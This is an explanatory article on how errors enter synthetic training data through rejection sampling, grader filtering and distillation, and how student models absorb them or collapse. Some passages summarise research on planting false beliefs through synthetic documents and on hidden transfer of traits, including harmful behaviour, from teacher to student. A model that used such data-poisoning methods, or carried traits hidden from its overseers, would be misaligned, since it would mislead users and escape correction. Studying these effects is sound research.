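Making more attempts at each question doesn't change these percentages, but it raises the share of harder questions in the training file. For example, a file might keep one accepted solution for each question that has any, from a set with equal numbers of easier and harder questions. With two attempts per question, 80% of the easier questions and 27% of the harder ones get in, and 23% of the kept solutions are wrong. With sixteen attempts, nearly all of the easier questions and 92% of the harder ones get in, and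 36% of the kept solutions are wrong.

If a pipeline kept every accepted solution, about 21% of them would be wrong however many attempts it made, because most would come from the easier questions. Developers have good reason not to keep them all, since a model learns little from a file full of easy examples. Rastogi and colleagues used only a tenth of the solutions to questions that their generator had solved in all four attempts. By their counts, this raised solutions to questions solved only once from about 3% of the total to about 10%.

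Rao and colleagues prove a general version of this effect. They consider questions for which the first accepted solution appears only at attempt N, so that the observed pass rate is 1/N. If the check passes the same share e of wrong solutions on every question, and we estimate the generator's ability from the observed pass rate, their equations reduce to

P(wrong | accepted) = (N − 1) × e/(1 − e)

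up to a maximum of 1. With e at 10%, the probability is 11% when N is 2, 33% when N is 4 and 78% when N is 8. At N = 10 it reaches 100%, because wrong solutions alone would then account for the whole pass rate. Estimating ability from a single success is crude, but Rao and colleagues show that the probability also rises with N in a Bayesian version that allows for the uncertainty.

### What experts found in accepted solutions

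To test the prediction, Rao and colleagues had the model Qwen3-8B attempt each mathematics problem up to eight times, and software compared its final answers with the stored ones. They then grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get at least one accepted and one rejected solution. In the "3–4" group, for example, the first two attempts failed and at least one of the next two passed.

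Three mathematics PhDs rechecked 100 randomly chosen accepted solutions from each group without knowing which group a solution came from. Two model graders rechecked 1,000 from each. They judged these shares of the accepted solutions to be wrong:

| Evaluator | 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 28.0% | 35.0% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 11.8% | 18.4% | 24.4% |
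| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 6.7% | 9.5% | 12.6% |

With 100 solutions per group, each human figure is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. The increase from 28% to 35% could be chance, but the rise to 49% probably isn't. The rise is less steep than the formula predicts with a constant e of 10%. This is unsurprising because real problems differ in how easy they are to answer correctly by luck.

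The 28% probably overstates the error rate of a typical training file, because the groups leave out problems on which the first two attempts both passed, and those are probably the cleanest. Only one expert judged each solution, so we don't know how often two experts would have agreed. The experts may also have applied a strict standard. The model graders had instructions to fail a solution with an unjustified jump, even if its answer was right. If the experts did the same, some of the solutions they failed had gaps in the argument but no false statements.

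The model graders' low figures suggest that a second filter would leave many faulty solutions in the data. If the experts were right, Qwen2.5-72B passed at least about three quarters of the faulty solutions in every group, and the DeepSeek model passed at least about half. Even if every solution they rejected in the hardest group was faulty, 42% of the solutions left after filtering with Qwen and 33% of those left after filtering with DeepSeek would still have been faulty. Both are older models, and a current one would probably do better.

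*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) also found that the share of right answers with faulty reasoning rose with the difficulty of the benchmark. Sampling more solutions did not solve the problem. Larger models did not always have lower rates. For example, Llama 3.1 70B had a higher rate than a specialised mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters.

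Much stronger models still write false steps before reaching right answers. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected solutions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 79 difficult physics questions. Of the 154 solutions with a correct final answer, 24 (15.6%) contained a false step. This figure is closer to a rate of factual errors than the figures from the mathematics PhDs, because missing proofs and unsupported but plausible claims didn't count as errors.

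However, the labels were hard to produce. Physicists annotated 174 of the 237 solutions, two language models debated all of them, and the lead author settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. For 16 of the 24 solutions, the label depended on the lead author's decision, so the true rate could easily be several points higher or lower.

*Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) reports a lower figure, with 66 of 996 correctly answered solutions (6.6%) receiving very low scores for their reasoning. This counts only the worst cases, so it could miss solutions with one false step among several good ones.

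### Wrong stored answers

Experts write wrong reference answers more often than one might expect. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked physicists for unpublished research calculations with answers that were easy to verify and hard to guess. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 49 of the 50 resulting problems correctly. At first it seemed to have failed several more, but the physicists rechecked their own solutions and found subtle errors. In each case, the corrected answer matched Astra's.

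A rejection-sampling filter that used the original answers would have discarded Astra's correct solutions. Chandra and colleagues describe finding the errors in those answers by following up apparent failures. That method works only where the model and the expert disagree, so it would miss a mistake they both made.

Older physics benchmarks are less reliable. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from specialists, and found that 16 had incorrect or unphysical reference answers. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues had faculty and graduate researchers trace the causes of 308 apparent errors on six benchmarks. They attributed 194 (63%) to a faulty question or reference answer, 95 to a grader that had rejected a correct answer, and only 19 to the model.

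On four of the benchmarks, the experts looked only at questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. Faulty questions are more common in that group, so the 63% is not the share of all reference answers that are wrong. The counts do show that at least 86 of the 202 text-only physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam (43%) had some defect, such as a wrong answer or a missing assumption.

Few training sets get this much expert attention, and Ansari and colleagues warn developers to expect errors in their training data and feedback too. The effect of a wrong reference answer depends partly on the generator. A strong generator may solve the problem correctly every time and never match the reference, so rejection sampling drops the question from the training set. A weaker generator, or one given many more attempts, may eventually produce the wrong answer that matches the reference and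 passes the filter.

Questions with no matching solution are sometimes kept for later training. Rastogi and colleagues saved 31,470 of them, nearly a quarter of the total, for reinforcement learning. In that stage, a model made up to 64 attempts at the harder questions and earned a reward for matching the reference answer. If faulty reference answers are concentrated among unsolved questions, as they were in the physics audit, this stage would reward some false conclusions. However, the team filtered out questions that the model almost never solved, which would have removed some with faulty reference answers.

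### Repairing failed attempts

Rao and colleagues propose making fewer attempts and repairing the failures. Their method, called PACE, trains on pairs of solutions, one preferred and one rejected, and raises the probability of the first relative to the second. The generator makes two attempts at each problem:

- If one passes and the other fails, they form a pair.
- If both pass, the method drops the problem.
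- If both fail, the model receives one of its failed attempts and the stored answer, and writes a corrected solution, which becomes the preferred member of a pair with a failed attempt.

This is fitted reasoning, so PACE tests for it. Software removes the final answer from the corrected solution, and the model must derive the answer again from the remaining steps. If the model doesn't reach the stored answer, PACE discards the correction.

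After four rounds of training Llama 3.1 8B, PACE averaged 22.2 across five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 20.7 for a standard method that made sixteen attempts per problem. PACE scored 57.5 to the standard method's 57.8 with Qwen3-4B, and 57.6 to its 56.9 with Qwen3-8B. PACE needed about a fifth to a quarter of the processing time. But most of this saving comes from making fewer attempts, because the standard method with only two attempts scored within a point of PACE on all three models.

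PACE's test checks whether the steps lead the model to the answer, not whether they are true. Rao and colleagues print one corrected solution to a problem where (2 + i)z = 1 + ai³, z is purely imaginary, and the goal is to find |a + z|. Writing z as bi gives b = −1 and 2b = −a, so a = 2. The solution loses the minus sign and writes 2b = a, which would make a equal to −2, but then states that a is 2 and reaches the stored answer, √5. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that minor logical errors remain. Their human experts examined ordinary accepted solutions rather than corrected ones, so nobody knows how many such errors PACE leaves.

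They also tested what happens when stored answers are wrong, by replacing 20% of them with "0". The following table shows how often each method found a solution that matched the false answer, and the average benchmark score after the first and fourth rounds, all with Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | Matched the false answer | Score, round 1 | Score, round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 2 attempts | 4.3% | 20.0 | 12.7 |
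| Standard, 16 attempts | 28.1% | 19.5 | 19.1 |
| PACE | 4.9% | 18.3 | 20.4 |

Sampling sixteen attempts produced a match with the false answer more than six times as often as sampling two, as the argument about sampling predicts. PACE kept the rate low because a model usually couldn't reach 0 by actually working through the problem. But the method with the fewest false matches also had by far the worst final score. Rao and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of training pairs, but the false answers had reduced its supply by only about 12%, so the collapse remains partly unexplained. Zero is also an unusually crude error. A wrong reference answer in real data is more likely to be a plausible mistake that a generator might also make.

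### Grading the steps

False steps can be caught by grading each step individually. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026), a survey, concludes that this makes the validity of each step visible but doesn't remove the need for an audit. How well it works depends heavily on where the step labels come from. People can write them, but a cheaper method has a model continue the solution many times from a given step and scores the step by how often the continuations reach the stored answer, which makes it another answer check. The step "Work began in 1925 and the bridge opened in 1928" would get a near-perfect score even if the dates were wrong, because nearly every continuation would subtract one date from the other and get the stored answer, three.

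The classifier that Kato and colleagues trained to recognise correct reasoning has the same limitation. They labelled reasoning "true" whenever the final answer was correct, so its training data included lucky guesses labelled as good reasoning. The classifier was still useful, since a small model scored 26.6% on a mathematics test with 200 labelled questions alone and 30.1% with the addition of 2,911 solutions that the classifier had selected from 100,000 unlabelled questions.

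Yeadon and colleagues tested whether graders do better with the reference answer. Eight models read each physics solution and reported whether it contained an error. Giving them the correct answer raised their average balanced accuracy from 0.637 to 0.796. The share of faulty solutions they caught rose by 30 percentage points when the final answer was wrong, but fell by 8 points (95% interval −20 to +3) when the final answer was right and a step was false. Faulty solutions that pass an answer check have right answers and false steps, so giving the grader the answer again is unlikely to help.

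*Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) takes the opposite approach and hides the final answer from the grader, so that a correct answer can't make the steps look better. The grader is trained on sound solutions to school mathematics problems and on copies in which another model has planted a particular type of error. A grader trained this way has to judge the steps, but planted errors may not resemble the ones that models make naturally.

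Even experts find it hard to say where a solution goes wrong. In a pilot study by Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed on whether a solution contained an error 86% of the time, but they named the same first false step only 43% of the time. Disagreement about the location of an error is a problem for training methods that reward or penalise individual steps, but not for a filter that discards whole solutions.

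Software can check every step of the solutions to some artificial problems. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) used generated word problems with a record of every quantity and the other quantities it depends on. They trained small models (124 million parameters) only on valid solutions to problems of up to 15 operations. On problems of that size, correct answers nearly always came with valid reasoning. At 23 operations, 31.6% of the correct answers had invalid reasoning.

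More than half of those invalid solutions had correct form and correct arithmetic but computed a quantity from the wrong inputs, so checking the arithmetic with a calculator would not have caught them. The software rejects a step that uses the wrong quantity even if that quantity happens to have the same value as the right one. Such a step would give the right number but misstate where it came from, much like the bridge solution.

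### Higher scores from flawed reasoning

The best counterargument is that training on flawed reasoning still raises benchmark scores. *STaR* and *Aryabhata* both raised them without checking the steps. Deng and colleagues deliberately put wrong attempts back into the training text. If the generator failed often enough on a problem, the training example contains one or more of its failed solutions, each followed by a short prompt to reflect, and then a correct solution. Otherwise it contains only a correct solution. With 100,000 examples, this raised DeepSeekMath 7B's average score on six mathematics benchmarks to 52.3%, from 50.2% with ordinary rejection sampling. Failed attempts with different wrong answers helped more than repeated versions of the same mistake.

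These examples mark the failed attempts as failures, but a lucky guess in a training file looks like any other correct solution. Puduppully and colleagues came closer to testing unmarked errors by training models on solutions in which they had shuffled 10% of the tokens in each sentence of the reasoning. None of these models' reasoning passed the software's checks, yet they answered 99.9% of the problems of familiar size correctly and 60.1% of the hardest ones, compared with 100% and 58.0% for models trained on valid reasoning.

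They also paired each problem with the reasoning from an unrelated one, leaving only the final answer correct. The resulting models still solved 82% of problems of familiar size, but that average came mostly from short problems. They scored 20% on problems with 15 operations, and on longer ones they did little better than a program that always answers zero, which gets about 15% right. False reasoning can evidently still help, but models do worse on harder problems if the reasoning is too false. These were very small models and artificial problems, so the exact limits won't carry over to large models.

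Benchmark scores are also a poor way to detect changes in the amount of faulty reasoning. Rao and colleagues' human check suggests that accepted solutions are much less reliable when they take more attempts to find. But when they limited every method to 5,000 training pairs, the standard method scored 21.3 with two attempts per problem and 21.4 with sixteen.

Most mathematics benchmarks grade only the final answer, as the filter does. A higher score is good evidence that a model solves more problems of the kind tested, and a developer who needs only the final number may reasonably care about nothing else. But the score doesn't measure how many false statements the reasoning contains, before or after training. Those statements matter for a model like *Aryabhata*, whose developers want students to learn from its steps, and when someone asks directly for a fact that had appeared only as a step.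 A model that wrongly dates the opening of the Aldermere Bridge to 1928 would still get full marks on a benchmark question about how long the bridge took to build, as long as its final answer was right.

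## What a student model learns from errors in its training data

Suppose the pair that dates the Aldermere Bridge to 1928 passes the grader and enters the training file. The student might then answer 1928 however someone asks about the bridge, or only when the question's wording resembles the wording in the file. Learning the false date might also make the student less reliable on other dates it used to get right. Or the pair might have no noticeable effect, perhaps because other examples give the correct date. Researchers have observed all of these outcomes, so an error in the data doesn't always become the same error in the model.

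### False claims that the grader accepts

In *Surprise Alone Learns Lies*, Metales and Grabenheinrich (2026) tracked false claims from the grader into the student. Their students were three open models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, trained with LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. Each student received a stream of short claims, including 400 true facts about invented people, such as a birthplace or profession, which no model could have known. In the main setting, another 171 claims were false. Half concerned the invented people, and half contradicted real facts that the student already knew.

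The software skipped claims to which the student already assigned a high probability, sent the rest to a grader, and trained the student on the ones the grader accepted. The researchers then counted a false claim about an invented person as absorbed if the student ranked the false value first among 12 to 18 possible values, which would happen by chance about 6% of the time. For a false claim about a real fact, the false value only had to rank above the true one.

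Without a grader, a student model that trained on every claim to which it assigned a low probability learned 99 to 100% of the false claims about known facts and 68 to 86% of those about invented people. Prior knowledge of the truth therefore did not protect against errors, although the two ranges come from different tests and the test for known facts was easier to fail.

The researchers then added a simulated grader that was right 60 to 90% of the time and always gave the same verdict on the same claim. The share of false claims that the student absorbed rose almost one for one with the share that the grader accepted, so in this setting nearly every false claim it accepted became an error in the student.

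The match was less exact in a later test that also included 100 changes to known facts. A grader that was right 90% of the time would accept about 10% of false claims, but the smallest student absorbed 18% of the false claims about known facts. Side effects probably explain much of the difference, because the same student also switched to a false answer on about 7% of real facts that never appeared in the stream.

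The student repeated far fewer false claims when the questions were reworded. Without a grader, a student answering freely in the wording it had trained on stated 98% of the false claims about known facts. With paraphrased questions, no version stated more than 37% of them. The share of true facts stated also fell, from 71–79% in the original wording to about 40% in paraphrases. A test that rephrases the training questions could therefore miss most of the false claims that a student would repeat if asked in the original wording.

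### True claims that the grader rejects

Real graders made very different mistakes from the simulated one. Metales and Grabenheinrich supplied a source sentence for about half of the true claims and told the grader that any source it received was correct. They also included legitimate updates, which are true claims that change a fact the models already know, as when an office gets a new holder. Two open models accepted these shares of each kind of claim:

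| Claim | phi4 (14B) | Llama 3.2 (3B) |
|---|---|---|
| False, about a known fact | 5.9% | 4.0% |
| False, about an invented person | 0.5% | 0% |
| True and new, with a source | 99% | 65% |
| True and new, without a source | 0% | 0% |
| Update, with a source | 30% | 40% |
| Update, without a source | 4% | 1% |

Both graders rejected every new fact that came without a source, and most of the updates even when the source was in the prompt. In a separate test without updates, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted about 2 of some 170 false claims but rejected about half of the true ones. The true claims it rejected were almost exactly those without a source. The student trained with this grader learned 51% of the new facts, compared with 86% for a student with a perfect grader.

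The prompt probably made the graders stricter, since it called the model "a strict fact-checker" and asked for a one-word answer. The updates may also have looked less plausible than real news, because the researchers made them by declaring false versions of known facts to be true. Even so, the results show that a training file can be almost free of errors because the filter has removed nearly everything the grader didn't already know, a loss that the residual error rate doesn't measure.

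One remedy is to give sources priority over the grader's verdict. In the version that Metales and Grabenheinrich tested, the software set aside claims that contradicted the student's original answers, then accepted any of them that matched a source. With phi4 as grader, the share of updates learned rose from 19% to 47%, and false claims fell from 23 to 9 per 1,000 training claims. This works only if the sources are reliable and current. In a test with the simulated grader, the share learned fell from 63% to 48% when 30% of the sourced updates had outdated sources.

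### Repetition and conflicting data

The students in these experiments saw each accepted claim several times. A version that trained on every claim but never revisited earlier ones learned 19% of the true new facts, while a version that revisited them learned 80%, though the two also differed in other ways. A false date that appears only once in a million training examples may have little effect on what a student learns.

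Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents that all supported one false fact, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. One such fact was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The model used the false temperature in tasks that didn't mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven. It usually kept to the false fact even when the prompt warned that it had just trained on something false, or when another model argued against it over several turns.

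The effect was weaker for claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as an inverse-cube law of gravity. Plausible technical falsehoods and invented recent events were much more durable, and a grader is also most likely to pass these kinds of error. Slocum and colleagues found that variety among the documents mattered more than simple paraphrasing. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that using fewer documents or adding more unrelated text also changed how far models adopted such facts.

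This matters for pipelines that turn one example into many. If a generator writes a hundred varied questions about the Aldermere Bridge and gives the wrong date of 1928 in all of them, the student is much more likely to use that date elsewhere than if the mistake had appeared only once.

Correct data can counteract errors, but how well it does so depends on the pattern of the errors. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The measure of the outcome was the correct solution's share of the probability:

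share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σᵢ P(falseᵢ))

The sum covers every wrong solution that the error-generating program could have written. A model that reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50%.

When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters preferred the correct solution, giving it a share of 59%. Smaller models did not. When one false rule produced all the errors of a given type, no model preferred the correct solution, and its share ranged from 43.5% to 48.8%. Most of the shortfall below 50% arose because the false solutions were slightly shorter. Against one false rule of a different design, the correct solution's share was 55.6%, so consistency alone doesn't determine the result.

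Krestnikov warns that comparing the correct solution with only one wrong solution exaggerates the preference for truth. If a model can't predict which error will appear, it spreads its probability over many of them, so the correct solution is more probable than any single error even when it has only half of the total. This distorts the measurement, but it helps users who see only the model's most probable answer. If half of the examples date the bridge to 1931 and the rest are scattered over ten other years, the top answer should still be 1931.

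A filter therefore tends to remove the scattered errors that would have harmed the student model least and to miss the recurring ones. Because recurring errors are consistent, little in the training data favors the truth over them unless correct examples outnumber them.

### Damage to other facts

In the 2024 paper *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Zorik Gekhman and colleagues found that it does. Models learned unfamiliar facts slowly, and as they learned them, they began to give wrong answers to questions they had previously answered correctly.

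In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect and looked for its cause. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 questions it could already answer and 8,000 it couldn't. The model's accuracy on a separate set of familiar questions first rose to 93% as it learned the format, then fell to 78% as it learned the new facts. When they left out the unfamiliar questions, accuracy ended at 95.8%.

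The unfamiliar answers in this experiment were true, so a perfectly accurate filter would not have prevented the damage. False answers are also new to the student and would presumably do similar harm, but Kaplan and colleagues didn't test that. Strict graders may help by rejecting unfamiliar facts. With phi4 as the grader, Metales and Grabenheinrich's student model kept 96% of the facts that had never appeared in the stream. With the simulated grader, which accepted far more claims, it kept 93%.

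Fine-tuning may cause the damage by rewarding the model for answering every question, even when it doesn't know the answer, which teaches it to guess. Kaplan and colleagues found stronger evidence for another explanation, that learning new names interferes with what the model knows about similar ones. After the model learned that an invented city called Bergadena is in Greece, it made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When random identifiers replaced the invented names, the model forgot almost nothing, even after learning a million new facts. A false claim about a place called Aldermere might therefore do more damage than one about a part number.

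Adding a penalty for moving away from the output probabilities of an earlier copy of the model reduced the loss of accuracy on familiar facts from about 15 points to 2. The fine-tuned model still learned almost as many new facts. Ordinary fine-tuning did less damage on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, the self-instruct dataset. Accuracy on familiar facts ended 7.4 points below the best level in any run, but only 2.6 points below where it had started.

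### Errors inherited from a teacher

In distillation, a student model can pick up the teacher's style far more easily than its knowledge, as Arnav Gudibande and colleagues argued in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's outputs, and human raters at first judged the results competitive with ChatGPT. More targeted tests showed that the students had copied ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but gained little factual accuracy.

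The difference arises because every example in the file demonstrates the style, while a particular fact may appear only once. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how strongly style transfers. A classifier could tell which of two models had written a response 96.5% of the time. After both models had trained on the same synthetic dataset, its accuracy fell to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

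Later research has shown that the training objective also matters. Some developers now use on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for each next token. Training then reduces a measure of the difference between the two models' probabilities, called the KL divergence, which has two directions. With T for the teacher's probabilities, S for the student's, and a sum over every possible next token v:

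forward KL = Σᵥ T(v) log(T(v)/S(v))

reverse KL = Σᵥ S(v) log(S(v)/T(v))

Suppose the teacher gives "1931" a probability of 90% and the student gives it 0.1%. With natural logarithms, that token contributes about 6.1 to the forward KL but only about −0.007 to the reverse KL, because reverse KL weights each token by the student's probability. Reverse KL can penalise the student for the wrong dates it favours, but barely pushes it towards a correct date that it almost never produces.

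Tang and Yang (2026) tested this in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, using random tables that turn pairs of digits into other digits and that a model could only memorise. Students trained with reverse KL correctly answered an average of 13% of questions about tables that only the teacher had known, but they reached 79% on a new skill, combining familiar tables in unfamiliar arrangements. Forward KL raised the score on the new tables from 11% to 54% for one model and from 33% to 94% for another.

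The failed answers looked competent. A student trained with reverse KL laid out every step in the correct format and carried each result into the next step, but wrote 0135 where the table gave 8135. The same pattern appeared with real questions about events in 2026, where the teacher answered 85% correctly but the student's score fell from 11.3% to 9.6%.

The objective also affects which mistakes a student inherits. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ErrOPD*, trained teachers to end a list one item too early in about 20% of their outputs, an error that the students almost never made. Forward KL raised the students' error rate by 13 to 23 percentage points within 42 training steps, and reverse KL by less than 0.05. For a choice between the error and the correct continuation, they derive how fast the student's log-odds of making the error change:

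forward: 2η(q − p)

reverse: 2ηp(1 − p)(logit q − logit p)

Here p is the student's probability of the error, q is the teacher's, η is the size of the training step, and logit p means log(p/(1 − p)). When q is 20% and p is 0.07%, the forward push is about 50 times as strong. Li and colleagues caution that the equations predict the direction of the change better than its speed.

Reverse KL delayed the error but didn't reliably prevent it. With five times as many steps, the student learned it in three of eight Qwen3 runs. Qwen3 students that already made the error in as few as 0.11% of their outputs adopted it within the original 42 steps. These errors were in formatting and database queries, so the result may not fully apply to factual errors. But it suggests that a student could easily learn a false date that it already gives occasionally.

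Most pipelines that use a training file fine-tune the student directly on the teacher's text, which works like forward KL. When Li and colleagues did this, the students made the error about as often as the teachers did. But on Qwen3, tests that checked only the student's most probable output missed the inherited error, because the correct ending was still more likely. A student that answers 1928 one time in five would also pass such a test.

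Measurements on real tasks are mixed:

- In *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (2026), distillation reduced the number of omissions in students of every size. But factual errors rose in the smallest student, with 0.6 billion parameters, and fell only in larger ones. The smallest student had learned to include more, without learning to get it right.
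- *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) found that medical students of this kind chose more correct answers after distillation while making more factual errors in their reasoning.
- *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) examined questions that students had answered correctly before distillation and failed afterwards. On questions of knowledge, the most common failure was an invented fact, which the paper attributes to overconfidence copied from the teacher.

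### Models that name the wrong maker

A student model can learn to repeat a statement that is true of its teacher but false of itself. "I was developed by OpenAI" is correct in an answer from GPT-4o, so a grader given the name of the model that wrote the answer has no reason to reject it. *Just Ask* (2026) found that 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer. Five named OpenAI, four DeepSeek and four Anthropic, and some named more than one. In *STEMMA* (2026), models that misidentified their developer mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

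A model that gives the wrong name for itself wasn't necessarily distilled from another model. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) points out that web text contains many outputs from other models, and that a model may make up an answer. It also found that Phi-4, which Microsoft trained heavily on GPT outputs, wasn't the model most prone to the mistake, probably because its developers had curated the data about its identity. The developers of LLM-jp-4 took a similar precaution by removing questions about the model itself.

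Correcting the name doesn't remove other traces of the teacher model. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), leading models guessed which developer's model had written a passage. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised most texts from earlier versions of Kimi, a model family from the Chinese company Moonshot, but attributed nearly every text from the newer Kimi K3 to Claude. US agencies have since reported that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5.

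### How much error training can tolerate

Models can learn a general skill from very noisy data. In 2017, David Rolnick and colleagues added 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled image of a handwritten digit, and their classifier still got more than 90% of new images right. The wrong labels had no consistent pattern, so the classifier could still learn the rule behind the correct ones. But a fact such as the opening date of the Aldermere Bridge doesn't follow from any rule, so a student model can't work it out from correct examples about other bridges.

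A student can also be more accurate than its teacher's mistakes would suggest. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) trained small models to classify sprays of particles from collisions. The students inherited some of the teacher's mistakes, but distillation removed many more mistakes than it added, except when a student trained without a teacher did better than the teacher. In those cases, distillation made the student worse.

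In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) had language models write text without any prompt, then fine-tuned them on it without a grader or quality filter. Qwen2.5-0.5B improved on reasoning, mathematics and code. The same procedure gave Llama 3.2 1B only small gains in comprehension and made its code worse. Text from the Llama model often harmed the Qwen model. The researchers conclude that such training brings out abilities the model already has, which would explain why false statements in the text did so little harm to the scores.

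*Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training* (2026) found that noisy synthetic examples helped a student somewhat but diluted the effect of better data. It recommends training on the synthetic data first and finishing with the better data.

The most direct test would remove the false examples from a training set, keep everything else the same, and question the student about the facts those examples got wrong. Neither the experiments with unfiltered text nor those in which flawed reasoning raised scores did this. They show that a student can learn a skill despite errors in the data, but they don't rule out that it also learned the errors.

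### Subliminal learning

A student can also acquire unwanted traits from data that contains no false statements. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They kept only the outputs that consisted entirely of numbers and trained a student on them. The student came to prefer owls too. The study later appeared in *Nature* as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, which reports that harmful behaviour can pass from teacher to student in the same way.

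No fact-checking grader could prevent this, because the numbers contain no factual claims. However, Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when teacher and student started from the same base model. According to Nature Asia, the traits they tested were simple, and the mechanism remains unclear.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is fragile. It was strongest when LoRA added a moderate number of parameters, and it disappeared when they trained all of the model's parameters. It also depended on the system prompt, the instructions given before a conversation. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers about favourites with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% with no system prompt, close to the 9% before training. The original study also found the effect in OpenAI's models, whose fine-tuning method is secret,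 so Nief and colleagues couldn't check whether their explanation holds there.

Ordinary training data may also pass a teacher's traits to a student. *Imprinting* (2026) had three versions of a teacher answer the same science questions. One version had been trained to accept harmful requests and another to avoid them. The study kept only responses with correct final answers, and none of these involved a harmful request or a refusal. It concludes that distillation can still shift a student's behaviour.

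These traits are all preferences or habits, but specific facts may sometimes pass from teacher to student in a similar way. Tang and Yang cite work by Freya Behrens and Lenka Zdeborová in which students recovered associations that a teacher had memorised but that never appeared in the students' training examples. Those students trained on the teacher's full probabilities, which carry much more information than the text a pipeline usually stores.

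## Model collapse, and what filtering changes

A student model often generates the next training file, so the next student inherits its errors and lacks whatever it lost. Model collapse is the degradation of models trained repeatedly on model output. The models usually lose rare content first. In severe cases, the last models produce nonsense or nearly the same text for every prompt.

The spread of a particular false fact is a different problem. Suppose a model can correctly state when a hundred bridges opened. After several rounds, it may answer "I don't know" for the twenty most obscure ones, having lost rare facts without gaining a false one. Another model might write about all hundred bridges with as much variety as before, but wrongly date the Aldermere Bridge to 1928 every time. A test of output variety would miss that error, just as a count of false statements would miss the first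 model's lost dates.

### How rare content disappears

Most later research builds on a 2024 *Nature* paper by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They describe an early stage of collapse, in which a model loses the improbable content in the "tails" of the data, and a late stage, in which its outputs barely resemble the original data and often vary very little. They trace both stages to three kinds of error. The main one is that a finite sample leaves things out. The other two are that a model may be unable to represent the data exactly and that training may not find the best fit.

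A fact can disappear through sampling alone. Suppose each document a model writes has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving the bridge's opening date, and in each round the model writes 10,000 documents to train its successor. The chance that none of them contains the date is (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the successor learns only from those documents, neither it nor any later model can recover the date.

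Shumailov and colleagues prove what happens when models are repeatedly trained on earlier models' output in an idealised case, where every model exactly reproduces the frequencies in its training file. Eventually only one item remains, and the chance that it is any given item equals that item's original frequency. The result applies to false answers too. If a model answers "1931" 90% of the time and "1928" 10% of the time, and each new model trains only on a sample of the previous model's answers, 10% of such loops will end with a model that always says 1928.

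Averaged over many loops, the error rate stays at 10%. But a developer runs only one loop, and its model ends up either always right or always wrong about the bridge. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) therefore argues that researchers should define collapse by the outcome of a single run instead of by an average.

Real language models decline less dramatically. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles, had it continue passages from them, and trained the next model on the continuations. When they kept none of the original text, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) on real articles started at 34 and rose by 20 to 28 points over the rounds. When they included a random 10% of the original text in each round, performance declined only slightly. Later models mostly wrote text that the first model found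 very probable, but they also produced some that the first model would never have written.

Ordinary sampling settings may cause much of model collapse. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, point out that training on exact samples from a model's own output has no systematic effect on the model, because the expected update is zero. In their experiment, Qwen3-1.7B answered 3,000 questions and trained on its own answers, five times over. The entropy of its answers, a measure of how varied its word choices are, fell by 60% over four rounds.

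Most of the fall in entropy came from training on each answer twice, and the rest from a sampling setting that drops improbable words. Without either, entropy stayed flat, although that version was run only once. OPT-125m was trained on the same text five or ten times, and its output was generated by searching for the most probable continuation, so the same causes probably contributed there.

### Keeping the earlier data

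In the harshest version of these experiments, each round discards all earlier data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, instead kept the real data and added each round's synthetic data to it. According to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), this prevented collapse in language models and image generators.

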